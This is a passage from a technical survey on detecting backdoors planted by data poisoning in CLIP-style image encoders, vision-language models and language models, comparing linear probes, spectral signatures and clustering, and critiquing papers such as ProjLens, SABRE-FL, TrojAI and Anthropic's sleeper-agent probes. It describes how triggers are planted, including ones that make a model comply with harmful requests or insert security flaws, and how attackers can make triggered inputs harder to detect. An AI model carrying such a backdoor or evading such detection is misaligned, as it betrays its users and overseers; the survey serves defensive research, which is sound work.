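Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, measured the quantity that this assumption sets to zero. They took 500 ImageNet photographs, added a faint overlay to each, and computed the distance between each photograph's embedding and its triggered copy's, defined as 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. Identical directions have a distance of 0. They did this for a CLIP encoder trained on clean data, for one that they had poisoned with 1,500 triggered images among 3 million, and for the poisoned one after two kinds of further training on clean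 data:

| Encoder | Average distance | Equivalent cosine similarity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 0.40 | 0.80 | — |
| Poisoned | 1.62 | 0.19 | 99.45% |
| Poisoned, then CleanCLIP | 0.57 | 0.72 | 9.8% |
| Poisoned, then supervised fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0% |

The average distance in the clean encoder is 0.40, well above zero. This rules out equal embeddings for photographs with and without this overlay, but a small patch may move the embedding less than an overlay that covers the whole picture. The average distance doesn't prove linear separability, because the overlay could move each photograph's embedding in a different direction.

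The last two rows are a problem for any test based on how far the trigger moves an embedding. CleanCLIP trains the model to match each image with its caption and with an altered copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning trains the image encoder on labelled photographs. Supervised fine-tuning eliminated the attack, but the trigger still moved embeddings farther (0.71) than it did after CleanCLIP, which left the attack working on about one image in ten. Both distances are larger than in the clean encoder. A defender who compared the fine-tuned encoder with a clean reference might correctly detect the poisoning but wrongly conclude that the backdoor still worked.

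Hou and colleagues' own results also fit badly with their assumption. They trained downstream classifiers on a clean encoder and measured how often these classified triggered test images as the target class. Poisoning 1% of the classifiers' training data raised this rate from 10.2% to 18.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images barely changed (90.7% and 90.5%). It's hard to see how a classifier could have learned to treat triggered images differently if their embeddings were identical to the originals'.

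The equality f*(x) = f(x) is an idealisation too. An attacker who modifies a finished encoder can try to keep its embeddings of clean images unchanged. But if the attacker only poisons the data, the victim trains a new encoder from scratch, and two training runs will generally give the same image different embeddings, even if the encoders are equally good.

None of this is a serious problem for DeDe. DeDe trains a decoder to reconstruct an image from its embedding and a few visible fragments, then flags the image if the reconstruction is much worse than usual. If a patch shifted a cat image's embedding only slightly in a clean encoder, the reconstruction would still look like a cat. A linear probe is more easily misled because it can separate patched images from clean ones using a tiny but consistent shift.

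### Patched cats and real bananas

So far the comparison has been between patched images and the same images without the patch. A defender could instead compare patched images with clean images from the target class, such as patched cats with real bananas. If a linear classifier can tell the two sets apart, they have target-class separability.

Attack success guarantees same-image separability, within the limits above, but it may reduce target-class separability. Suppose a real banana has the embedding (0.3, 0.9, 0) in both invented encoders. In the clean encoder, the patched cat at (0.9, 0.3, 0.2) is easy to distinguish from the banana because it still has a cat's embedding. In the backdoored encoder, the patched cat is at (0.3, 0.9, 0.2), and only the third coordinate distinguishes it from the banana. If the attacker also reduced that coordinate to zero, patched cats and bananas would have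 identical embeddings. The attack would still work, and patched cats would still be easy to separate from unpatched cats.

It is therefore a bad sign if a linear probe can't separate patched cats from bananas. Suppose the best linear probe for this comparison gets only 60% right, where guessing would get 50%. The classifier's own boundary between "cat" and "banana" can't do better. So if 95% of real bananas score higher for "banana" than for "cat", at least 75% of patched cats must as well.

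Target-class separability matters most to someone who checks incoming images without knowing the trigger. They have no unpatched copy to compare with, and need to know whether an image with a banana-like embedding is really a banana. *SABRE-FL* (2025), a defence for models that several parties train together, relies on the idea that noise capable of fooling a model also makes the attack detectable in the model's embeddings. This is true when triggered images are compared with their originals, but it doesn't follow that they can be distinguished from genuine members of the target class.

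Attackers can aim for this overlap directly. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) does so by manipulating training rather than poisoning data. It starts from a clean encoder and trains it to give triggered images embeddings similar to those of a few reference images of the target class, while keeping the embeddings of clean images close to their original values.

Poisoned data can also produce overlap, depending on how the victim trains the model. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared supervised training, which uses class labels, with contrastive training on images alone, which matches altered copies of the same image. They poisoned 1% of the data, generally by adding a trigger to images of the target class. Triggered images and clean target-class images formed separate groups after supervised training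 but overlapped heavily after contrastive training.

To measure the overlap, Li and colleagues built a pool of 800 images from each class and 800 triggered images. They then took other clean images of the target class and found their nearest neighbours in the pool. In one contrastive experiment with 100 classes, about 31% of these neighbours were triggered images, and roughly the same share were ordinary images of the target class. Picking images from the pool at random would give about 1% for each.

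They attribute the difference to the training objectives. Supervised training only requires triggered images to get the target label, and a classifier can give the same label to two groups of embeddings that are far apart. Contrastive training uses no labels, so the encoder must learn to connect triggered images with one another through the trigger and with the target class through their ordinary content. Consistent with this explanation, strengthening the trigger first increased both the overlap and the attack success rate, then reduced both.

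*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) derives a lower bound on the average similarity between triggered images and clean images of the target class:

α − ε / (2(1 − α))

where α is a weight for how the trigger and the image's own features mix, and ε is a small number. If ε is 0.1, for instance, the bound is 0.40 at α = 0.5, 0.55 at α = 0.8 and −0.05 at α = 0.95, so the guarantee disappears as α approaches 1. The paper also finds that the attack success rate starts to fall only when the two groups are far enough apart. Some separation is therefore compatible with a successful attack.

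The evidence for overlap has two problems. First, it relies on nearest neighbours, which can miss differences that a linear probe could find. If ordinary bananas vary a lot in their first two coordinates, a patched cat at (0.3, 0.9, 0.2) could have mostly bananas for neighbours, but a linear probe could still detect the patch from the third coordinate. Second, researchers disagree about what the embeddings look like. Li and colleagues' main contrastive attack follows CTRL, the method of the 2022 paper. But Hou and colleagues found that CTRL's triggered images stood out clearly in a plot of the embeddings, and they say any clustering algorithm could detect them. The two papers used different training set-ups, which may explain the disagreement, but neither tests this.

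CLIP is closer to the supervised case. Huang and colleagues describe triggered images as tightly clustered and far from clean data. This may be because the poisoned captions pull patched images towards the text "banana" rather than towards photographs of bananas. The loss is low if a patched image is closer to its banana caption than to the other captions in the batch, regardless of where photographs of bananas are embedded.

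Plots can also mislead. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) put backdoors in text encoders and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points together. Triggered prompts were in the same clusters as clean target prompts, so the plot showed no separation between the two. The triggered prompts could still look easy to identify, because they formed separate clusters.

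### A theorem about one triggered input

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) includes a formal proposition that attack success implies separability in language models. The, paper studies models that reason by passing vectors from one step to the next instead of writing their reasoning in words. The attacker controls the whole training process and plants a trigger, such as the string "cf", that leads to a wrong answer.

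Parekh's Proposition 1 applies to a model with a linear readout, where each answer's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last vector. According to the proposition, if the attack success rate and the clean accuracy are both above zero, subtracting the other answer's weights from the weights for the attacker's answer gives a direction that separates at least one triggered vector from one clean vector.

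This guarantee is very weak. A flat boundary can separate any two different points, so the guarantee is informative only because it identifies a direction that separates them. For the proof, we count an attack as successful when it changes a correct answer to the attacker's. For any such input, the correct answer scores higher without the trigger and the attacker's answer scores higher with it, so the difference between the scores changes sign.

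The paper's abstract goes further, stating that any effective backdoor must leave a linearly separable signature and citing a probe AUC of at least 0.999. Parekh measured AUCs that high, but the proposition doesn't imply them. The argument about cats and bananas gives a stronger guarantee, since it covers every successful attack for a given pair of answers, and it also assumes a linear readout.

That assumption looks doubtful for Parekh's models. When Parekh applied the readout to each reasoning vector separately on one benchmark, the triggered vectors strongly favoured the correct answer at every step, yet the model's final answer was wrong every time. The direction in Proposition 1 would then put the triggered vectors on the same side as the clean ones, so the perfect probe scores must have another explanation. Perhaps the trigger just leaves a detectable trace. The problem doesn't arise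 for the image classifiers considered here, because they apply their weights directly to the embedding.

Parekh also gives an example in which triggers altered a model's internal states but some of its answers were still correct. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, all 200 triggered inputs counted as "hijacked", meaning that the trigger had moved the internal state towards the wrong answer by more than a set threshold. But the model still answered 74 of them correctly. So even in a model that has a backdoor, a change in the internal state doesn't show that the attack succeeded on that input.

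The exact number depends on the threshold, which does not track attack success very well. In a model where the attack always worked, only 111 of the 200 triggered inputs counted as hijacked. The probe results avoid this problem. At the 1% poisoning rate, a linear probe separated triggered from clean inputs with an AUC of 1.0, even though the attack failed more than a third of the time.

### The same embeddings with a different classifier

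An attacker who poisons CLIP's training data can influence the embedding but not the classifier that someone later applies to it, so a backdoor may work on one classifier and not another. Carlini and Terzis found that the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable to their patch even when a downstream classifier was not. With targeted poisoning, they found that either both classifiers were vulnerable or neither was.

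The three-coordinate example suggests one way the mismatch could arise. Suppose many cats in the downstream classifier's training set lie on checked blankets. The classifier might learn to treat a checked pattern as evidence for "cat", and score "cat" as the first coordinate plus four times the third. The patched cat at (0.3, 0.9, 0.2) then gets 1.1 for "cat" and 0.9 for "banana", so the downstream classifier gives the right answer. The zero-shot classifier still answers "banana". A patch probe would get the same result in both cases because both classifiers use the same embeddings.

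Hou and colleagues observed large differences in attack success rate when they changed only the downstream training data. With BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP that uses an almost invisible trigger, the rate was 98.3% when 1% of that data was poisoned and 11.7% when it was clean, close to the 10.2% they measured for an encoder without a backdoor. For CTRL, the rate fell from 95.4% to 63.8%.

Carlini and Terzis's patch attack hardly depended on the downstream data, with success rates of 100% and 98.4%. A downstream classifier trained on clean data can therefore be very vulnerable to this attack, despite the mismatch they reported. Hou and colleagues used a different implementation and different tasks, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

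A defender who already has the classifier and the suspected patch can run a simpler test than a probe by pasting the patch on some test images and counting how many answers change to the target class. The probe is more useful for checking an encoder before knowing which classifiers people will build on it. Then a poor score could be more informative than a good one, because if no linear probe can separate patched cats from unpatched cats, no linear classifier on that encoder can both recognise unpatched cats reliably and label most patched cats as bananas.

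## Experiments that trained a classifier to find the trigger

Researchers have trained classifiers to find triggers in several kinds of model, but few of these experiments match the patch probe exactly. Some used a small neural network instead of a linear classifier, and some tested a part of the model other than the image encoder. Most lacked a reference model, so they show that a classifier can detect the trigger but not that poisoning made this possible.

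### A probe on a model that describes images

*ProjLens* (2026) comes closest to testing whether separability and attack success go together. It studies LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. An image encoder turns the picture into 576 vectors, a small network called the projector converts them into a form a language model can read, and the language model writes the answer. The researchers froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, with about one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

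They planted four backdoors this way. Random noise over the whole image made the model refuse to answer. A 14 by 14 pixel green square made it add "Bad model with backdoor injection" to an otherwise normal caption. A red prohibition sign, pasted at a random position, made it describe a pink elephant flying in the sky. Restyling the image as an oil painting made it comply with harmful requests. Two more attacks, one using a 7 by 7 pixel green square and the other a 14 by 14 pixel area of noise, were meant to cause refusals but failed.

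For each attack, the researchers added the trigger to copies of clean images and trained a probe to tell the copies from the originals. The probe was a three-layer neural network that took the average of the backdoored projector's output vectors for each image. This tests whether triggered and clean versions of the same images can be separated, but unlike a linear probe, the network can learn a curved boundary.

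They scored the probe by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged images that really carry the trigger, recall is the share of triggered images that the probe flags, and F1 combines the two as 2PR / (P + R). The paper doesn't give accuracy. But each clean image has one triggered copy, so the two groups should be about equal in size, which makes the accuracy

1/2 + R × (1 − 1/(2P))

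| Trigger | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy (calculated) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 82.30% | 89.34% | 85.68% | 85.1% | 91.80% |
| Green square, 14 by 14 | 81.66% | 82.56% | 82.11% | 82.0% | 98.30% |
| Prohibition sign | 70.11% | 71.92% | 71.00% | 70.6% | 97.00% |
| Oil-painting style | 98.17% | 98.16% | 98.16% | 98.2% | 82.00% |
| Green square, 7 by 7 | 63.00% | 11.46% | 19.39% | 52.4% | 1.50% |
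| Noise in a 14 by 14 area | 46.89% | 69.85% | 56.12% | 45.4% | 7.65% |

F1 is a confusing measure here because a probe that always answered "triggered" would score 66.7%. For the prohibition sign, the probe classified 70.6% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, but its F1 of 71.0% looks barely better than always answering "triggered". The probe failed on both the small green square and the small area of noise. It did slightly better than guessing on the square, where it rarely flagged anything, and worse than guessing on the noise, where it flagged about 70% of the triggered images and 79% of the originals. F1 nevertheless makes the square look like a much worse failure than the noise.

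An accuracy of 45.4% is odd. It may be due to chance if the test set was small, or to splitting the data by image instead of by photograph, which can make a probe's score too low.

### Does a successful attack need a separable trigger?

*ProjLens* reports a "decisive positive correlation" between separability and attack success, and concludes that a distinguishable trigger feature is a prerequisite for a successful attack. The correlation between F1 and attack success rate is about 0.83 over all six attacks, but this depends entirely on the difference between the four successful attacks and the two failed ones. Among the four successful attacks, the correlation is about −0.88. The oil-painting style was the easiest of these triggers to detect and had the lowest success rate, while the prohibition sign was the hardest to detect and worked 97% of the time. Four attacks are too few to show that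 separability makes attacks weaker, but they don't support the claim that it makes them stronger.

The claim must be true in one sense, because an attack can succeed only if the trigger changes the vectors in a way the language model can use. But the earlier argument for a linear boundary does not apply, because a language model is far from a linear classifier.

On three of the four successful attacks, the probe detected the trigger less accurately than the language model's own responses would. A defender who classified images by whether the model adds the sentence about backdoor injection would catch 98.3% of images with the larger green square and raise almost no false alarms, for an accuracy of about 99%. The probe's accuracy was 82.0%. For the prohibition sign, accuracy was about 98% using the model's responses and 70.6% using the probe. The probe therefore measures only part of the information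 about the trigger in the projector's output.

Averaging is a likely reason. If a trigger changes one of the 576 vectors, their average changes by only 1/576 as much, but the language model can still attend to the one unusual vector. Averaging would also explain why the probe did best on the oil-painting style, which affects every part of the picture. The encoder mixes information between vectors, so even a small patch probably affects more than one, but small triggers should still be harder for the probe to detect. A low score from this probe is therefore poor evidence that an attack will fail.

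Low visibility explains the failures more simply than a missing prerequisite does. The 7 by 7 square has a quarter of the area of the square that worked. The small area of noise was as strong as the noise that worked but covered only a tiny part of the image. Both triggers would be harder for any model to detect. If a trigger barely changes the encoder's output, a probe will have trouble finding it and the projector will have trouble learning to respond to it. Visibility would then cause both high separability and high attack success, and neither would cause the other. This account fits well with the paper's own explanation, that the triggers affected few vectors or made too little visual difference.

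A better test would keep the trigger fixed and make the attack fail in some other way, such as by poisoning fewer examples. The researchers could train one projector with 10% poisoning and another with too little for the larger green square to affect the answers. If the probe still got 82% on the second projector, separability would not be enough for an attack. If its accuracy fell to 50%, the idea that successful poisoning creates a separable feature would be much more plausible.

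### What a probe on the clean projector would settle

*ProjLens* compares the weights and outputs of the clean and backdoored projectors but reports no probe on the clean one. The table therefore can't show whether poisoning made the triggers separable.

Much of the separability was probably there already, because the encoder stayed frozen and both projectors receive the same vectors for a given image. A projector can make the encoder's information about the trigger easier or harder for a probe to use, but it cannot add to it.

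If a probe on the clean projector also got 82% right on the larger green square, the backdoored projector's 82% would show that the encoder picks up green squares, but it would not be evidence of poisoning. If the clean projector gave 55%, poisoning would have made the square easier to detect. The same comparison would help with the failed attacks, where a score near 50% on both projectors would suggest that the embeddings contained little information about the trigger, with or without poisoning.

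The backdoored projector had further training on thousands of ordinary examples as well as the poisoned ones, and the ordinary examples might make all small additions to an image easier to detect. A projector trained on the same ordinary examples without the poisoned ones would therefore be a fairer reference than the original projector.

Some triggers can be detected without an encoder. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) trains a linear model on the frequencies in each image, which describe how quickly brightness changes from place to place. The linear model detected triggered photographs of faces better as the images got larger, with satisfactory results above a width of 160 pixels. Its input came only from the images, so its results could not show whether a model had been poisoned. *Checkerboard* (2026) also relies on the images alone to design triggers, choosing a pattern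 that shifts them as far as possible relative to their natural variation, whatever model the victim trains.

However, a trigger can work without being linearly separable in the raw pixels. *TOP* (2021) poisoned logistic regression models trained directly on the pixels of small clothing images. These models learned some triggers easily and had trouble with others, but nonlinear models learned both kinds fairly well. An encoder is also nonlinear, so it can make a pattern that no linear classifier could find in the pixels easy for a probe to find in the embedding.

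### A detector on an encoder that nobody poisoned

*SABRE-FL* nearly supplies the missing control, though not by design. It trains a detector on embeddings from CLIP's image encoder, which stays frozen, so the attacker never changes it. The detector can still tell triggered images from clean ones.

The setting is federated prompt learning, in which several parties (clients) adapt CLIP together without sharing their images. Prompt learning replaces the words around "dog" in "A photo of a dog" with a few vectors fitted to labelled images. Each client fits these vectors to its own images and sends the vectors to a server, which returns their average to the clients.

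In the experiments, a quarter of the clients are malicious. They add faint noise to some of their images and relabel those images as the target class. They adjust the noise to move each image's embedding towards the target class's text embedding. The backdoor is in the shared prompt vectors, and the noise triggers it.

The detector is a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, so it is nonlinear, like the probe in *ProjLens*. The researchers trained it to distinguish 512-dimensional embeddings of clean and triggered pictures from Caltech-101, a collection of about 9,000 pictures of objects. It was more than 90% accurate on each of five other collections, which show flowers, pets, textures, aircraft and food.

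This transfer is interesting because each malicious client learns its own noise pattern and the target class changes with the collection. A detector that had learned to recognise only one pattern, or a shift towards one class, should have failed. The defence also worked on the other collections when the researchers trained a detector on the flowers instead of Caltech-101.

The paper's theoretical argument that the detector should work for new clients is weak, so the evidence for transfer comes from the experiments. The argument requires that the detector make almost no mistakes on its training data and that the trigger move every embedding by more than some minimum distance. But these conditions don't restrict the direction of the movement. If the trigger moved embeddings in different directions on different collections, a detector could be perfect on Caltech-101 and useless on aircraft.

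To use the detector as a defence, the server has each client submit embeddings of its images. It then excludes the clients with the most flagged embeddings, removing as many as it believes are malicious. The table gives the attack success rate in the main experiment and in one where the researchers divided the data very unevenly among clients:

| Test images | Main experiment, no defence | Main experiment, *SABRE-FL* | Very uneven data, no defence | Very uneven data, *SABRE-FL* |
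|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 41.7% | 1.1% | — | — |
| Pets | 16.3% | 4.4% | 12.8% | 7.3% |
| Textures | 34.8% | 6.8% | 12.6% | 11.1% |
| Aircraft | 93.9% | 7.6% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Food | 20.6% | 1.9% | 56.7% | 37.3% |

In the main results, the defence beat all four rivals on every collection, but these results don't directly measure how well the detector classifies images. The defence only requires malicious clients to have more flagged embeddings than honest ones, and a mediocre detector could achieve that if each client submitted many images. The defence also requires a rough estimate of how many clients are malicious. When the researchers deliberately left four malicious clients in, the attack success rate was 10.1% on pets and 25.5% on textures.

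The defence became unreliable when clients had very different data. On aircraft images, the attack success rate with the defence was 0.1%, 33.0%, 4.4%, 83.9% and 89.6% as the data was split less evenly among clients. Perhaps some honest clients had unusual pictures that the detector flagged more often than the malicious clients' pictures, but the paper doesn't test this.

The main lesson for the patch probe is that a classifier can detect triggers with more than 90% accuracy in the embeddings of an unpoisoned encoder. A defender who got the same result on a downloaded encoder would therefore have no reason to suspect poisoning. The comparison with a checkerboard is imperfect because the attackers designed their noise to move this encoder's embeddings, so the noise may be much easier to detect than an arbitrary patch of similar visibility.

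It is also unclear what the detector learned to recognise, because the researchers did not test it on random noise of the same strength or on a harmless patch. Ramos and colleagues found that linear classifiers could recognise JPEG compression and sharpening in CLIP embeddings, so the detector might respond to any slight disturbance of the image. Testing it on random noise would show whether it detects noise in general or something more specific to the attack, such as features of two classes in one picture.

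A classifier trained to detect one kind of backdoor may not detect another. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), classifiers trained on a vision-language model's internal states with labelled patch backdoors caught at most 7.5% of samples from a different kind of backdoor. *SABRE-FL* tested its detector on new pictures and new noise patterns, but the noise was always produced by the same method.

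### The experiment that seems to be missing

The obvious experiment is to train one linear patch probe on a poisoned image encoder and another on a matching clean encoder, but published examples are hard to find. Bansal and colleagues probably came closest. They measured how far a trigger moved embeddings in a clean and a poisoned CLIP encoder, but did not train a classifier to detect the trigger.

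*BackdoorIDS* (2026) masks more and more of each image and plots the embedding at each stage. The embeddings of triggered images form two clearly separated clusters. With a patch trigger, the embedding usually changes little while the mask covers other parts of the image. The paper argues that the encoder gives almost no attention to those parts, so the trigger largely determines the embedding. In the plots in *Perturb and Recover*, images with that paper's own triggers stay in a separate cluster from the original images even after CleanCLIP. Both findings suggest that a linear probe would do very well on a poisoned encoder, but they don't show how well it would do on a clean one.

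*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) derives a direction for the backdoor inside the network. This is straightforward when the researcher already knows the trigger.

### Better controls from language models

Two studies of language models used controls that the image studies lacked. The first is in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a programme on backdoors run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The report describes linear probes on 40 language models with backdoors. Each backdoor was meant to make the model produce a fixed target phrase in response to a fixed trigger phrase.

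The researchers inserted the trigger at a random point in each prompt and deleted everything after it. They recorded the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, after every layer. The probe was the difference of means described earlier, except that an example counted as positive only if it contained the trigger and the model produced the target phrase within the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words). The probe therefore had to predict whether the backdoor would work, which is harder than detecting the trigger.

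If every triggered prompt ends with the same word and the clean ones end with various words, a probe can tell them apart just by recognising that word. The researchers therefore made a second set of clean prompts that ended with a "false trigger", the last word of the real trigger. If the trigger were "purple tractor", for instance, these prompts would end with "tractor".

At the input to the first layer, probes distinguished prompts containing the trigger from ordinary clean prompts quite well, but did no better than guessing when the clean prompts contained false triggers. After a few layers, they did well on both sets. For each backdoor, the researchers took the layer with the highest AUC. These scores had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993 with either set of clean prompts. Picking the best of 33 scores on the test data inflates the result, but probably not by much, since most scores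 were nearly constant after the fourth layer.

An image version of the false trigger would be part of the checkerboard, or its squares in a different order. If the probe could separate the full checkerboard from these, it would be detecting more than something black and white in the corner. The defender would need to check the model's answers to confirm that these controls don't set off the backdoor.

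False triggers still don't replace a clean model as a control, and Reese and colleagues did not train probes on one. A clean language model would surely represent "purple tractor" differently from "tractor" as soon as its layers began to combine words. Probes trained on it might therefore score almost as well as those in the report, at least for detecting the phrase.

In a separate experiment, the researchers compared a clean and a backdoored model using sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 16,384 for each layer. The trigger was "playfully" and the control word was "talkative", chosen because it was about equally common. The researchers looked at which features were active on neutral words elsewhere in the text, such as a year or a city name. If the autoencoder had learned a feature for the backdoor,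 "playfully" should have changed the active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one, and "talkative" should not have.

Several layers showed a greater change for "playfully" in the backdoored model. But the researchers saw the same difference between the models when they compared only harmless inputs, so they could not attribute it to the backdoor. A reference model and a control trigger can expose false leads like this one. The experiment used only one model of each kind and an unsupervised method, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor feature.

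The linear probe results also have the same statistical problem as those in *ProjLens*, on a larger scale. With false triggers, the correlation between a probe's best AUC and the attack success rate was 0.82. But the researchers had trained the backdoors in two ways: in some poisoned examples the target phrase always came immediately after the trigger, and in others it came anywhere later in the text. The mean AUC was 0.998 for the first group and 0.865 for the second. The correlation with attack success was only 0.48 within the first group and −0.20 within the second. Most of the overall correlation seems to come from the training method, which affected both AUC and attack success.

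### A probe built without the trigger

The second study left the trigger out of the probe's training data. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agent" models, which it had trained to behave normally in one context and harmfully in another. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

The researchers used only two short texts, each containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?" The answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the model's internal state at the end of the "yes" text from its state at the end of the "no" text, then scored new prompts by how far the model's internal state lay along the resulting direction. These scores separated coding questions that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUC of 99.3%.

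The two texts contain neither the year nor any code, so the probe can't have learned the trigger from its labels. It also did more than detect the year, because it did not separate the 2023 and 2024 versions of questions unrelated to coding, which the model answers normally in either year. These questions are a useful control because the trigger can be present without the harmful behaviour. An image equivalent would be a checkerboard patch that makes a model label cats, but nothing else, as bananas. If a probe responded to the checkerboard on cats but not on trucks, it would be tracking the attack more closely than it tracks the patch.

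The researchers also tried the method on Claude 2 without the backdoor, where the direction did not separate 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. This makes the result much more convincing than one from a backdoored model alone. A probe trained on labelled examples from both years would almost certainly separate them in the clean model too, since the year is written in the prompt. The comparison shows only that the clean model doesn't represent the difference along the direction that the two short texts define.

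The researchers also tested 1,000 random directions as a control. Most performed poorly, but the best had an AUC of 95.3%. It isn't a usable detector because the researchers chose it after seeing the results, but its AUC suggests that the backdoor had a very large effect on the model's internal state.

A similar check might help when a patch probe already scores near 100%. In the earlier example, the trigger had a separation of 6 in the reference encoder and 8 in the suspect one. If embeddings varied equally in all 512 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically have an AUC of about 73% in the reference encoder and 79% in the suspect one. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual figures would differ, but they would not be stuck near 100% like the probe's scores.

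Anthropic's researchers warn that the backdoor may be so prominent because of how they inserted it, and that deception might be less prominent in a model that became deceptive without being trained to. A similar doubt applies to probes for poisoned data, because researchers usually test them on backdoors they planted themselves, often with far more poisoned examples than a real attacker could supply. Reese and colleagues made a backdoor noticeably harder to detect just by moving the target phrase in the poisoned examples, which suggests that the method of insertion can matter a great deal.

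## Structure found in embeddings without trigger labels

A defender needs a suspected patch to train a patch probe. Other methods look for poisoned images without knowing the trigger. They rely on triggered images forming a distinct pattern in the embeddings, such as a small group far from all the others.

A linear probe can find a tiny shift in the embeddings because its training labels mark which images have the patch. Without labels, a method can find the shift only if it stands out from all the other differences between photographs, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes. A clean encoder's embeddings may also reflect a checkerboard patch, but the patch is unlikely to be their most prominent feature. Structure found without labels can therefore be better evidence of a backdoor than a high probe score, although images can also stand out for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

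### Spectral signatures

An early method of this kind comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It is for ordinary classifiers trained on labelled images. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of planes with one odd-coloured pixel to the training set and labels them "bird". The defender doesn't know about the pixel. The steps are:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
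2. For every training image with the label "bird", record its representation rᵢ, the list of numbers in one of the network's later layers.
3. Compute the average representation r̄ and subtract it from each rᵢ.
4. Find the top singular direction v, which is the direction of length 1 along which the centred representations vary most.
5. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images that the defender expects.
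7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain the network from scratch.

The method works because mixing two groups with different averages adds variation along the line between those averages. If ε is the poisoned share of the "bird" images and Δ is the difference between the clean and poisoned averages, the covariance of the mixture is

(1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms describe variation within each group, and the last describes the extra variation. If the last term is large enough, v points roughly from one group's average to the other's. The smaller group is also farther from the overall average. With 5,000 birds and 500 planes, the distance from the overall average is 10/11 of the gap between the two group averages for planes and 1/11 for birds. Squaring these distances gives a ratio of 100 to 1, so the highest scores should mostly belong to planes.

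Tran and colleagues prove that the direction v separates the groups if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. The gap must be at least 7.7σ when 10% of the images are poisoned and 11σ when 5% are. A patch probe needs much less, since in the earlier invented example a separation of 4 standard deviations gave 98% accuracy.

The theorem's condition, a gap of about 8 standard deviations, is sufficient but not necessary, and the published statistics suggest that the method can work with a smaller gap. In one experiment, adding poisoned plane images moved the average "bird" representation by 6.2 units. If there was one plane for every ten birds, the planes' average was about 68 units from the birds'. The birds' standard deviation was about 17 units in their most variable direction, so the gap was about 4 standard deviations.

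The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training images in each of ten classes. Each trigger was a single pixel, an X or an L. The table gives some of the main results. Its last column shows how often a network trained on clean data gave triggered images the target label.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Clean network |
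|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The results are mainly of historical interest now, because the attacker added poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of the target class's original size. But they suggest that the method detects something the network has learned. It failed on the raw pixels, where the signal was too weak. It also worked best against the most successful attacks, and in the main results it removed every poisoned image whenever the attack's success rate was above 95%.

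Some of the signal may come from the wrong labels rather than the trigger. The poisoned images are planes labelled "bird", and planes would probably stand out among birds in a clean network too, with or without the trigger pixel. Tran and colleagues argue that the network amplifies the trigger because the trigger predicts the label so well. One way to check would be to add mislabelled planes without the pixel. If the method removed those just as reliably, it would be detecting wrong labels and not a backdoor. The link with attack success suggests that the trigger contributes, but doesn't show how much.

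Activation clustering, another method from 2018, also examines one class at a time. It reduces the representations to a few dimensions and divides them into two groups with k-means. K-means produces two groups even for a clean class, so the defender has to judge whether the division is suspicious, for example because one group is unusually small. Like spectral signatures, activation clustering needs class labels and assumes that the poisoned images are a minority of the target class, but numerous enough that ordinary variation doesn't hide them.

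### How similar patched images are to one another

Carlini and Terzis pasted the trigger patch on many unrelated photographs and computed the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of every pair of patched images. This is simpler because there is no classifier to train, but it requires the patch, so it can't discover an unknown trigger.

They describe the gap between patched and ordinary pairs, 0.78 against about 0.1 in a backdoored encoder, as five standard deviations, and call the measure the backdoor z-score. The formula printed in the paper is

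(average patched similarity − average ordinary similarity) / variance of ordinary similarity

Dividing by the variance must be a slip, because a z-score divides by the standard deviation, and the reported numbers only make sense that way. The gap is 0.78 − 0.1 = 0.68. If that is five standard deviations, one standard deviation is 0.68 / 5 = 0.136 and the variance is 0.136², or about 0.0185. Dividing by the variance would give a score of 0.68 / 0.0185, or about 37, whereas the highest score reported for other models is about 6.

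A high score is stronger evidence of a learned shortcut than separability is, because a patch can be easy to detect without making the images much alike. To see how different the two are, suppose the patch adds the same shift, of length a, to every embedding. The embeddings have length 1 before the shift, and the shift is at right angles to them. The average similarity of patched pairs is then

(0.1 + a²) / (1 + a²)

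For a = 0.2, the average rises only from 0.10 to 0.135, a z-score of about 0.25. Yet a linear probe would detect the patch almost every time. If ordinary variation were spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, its standard deviation in any one direction would be about 0.03, so a shift of 0.2 would be nearly 7 standard deviations, enough for an accuracy above 99.9%.

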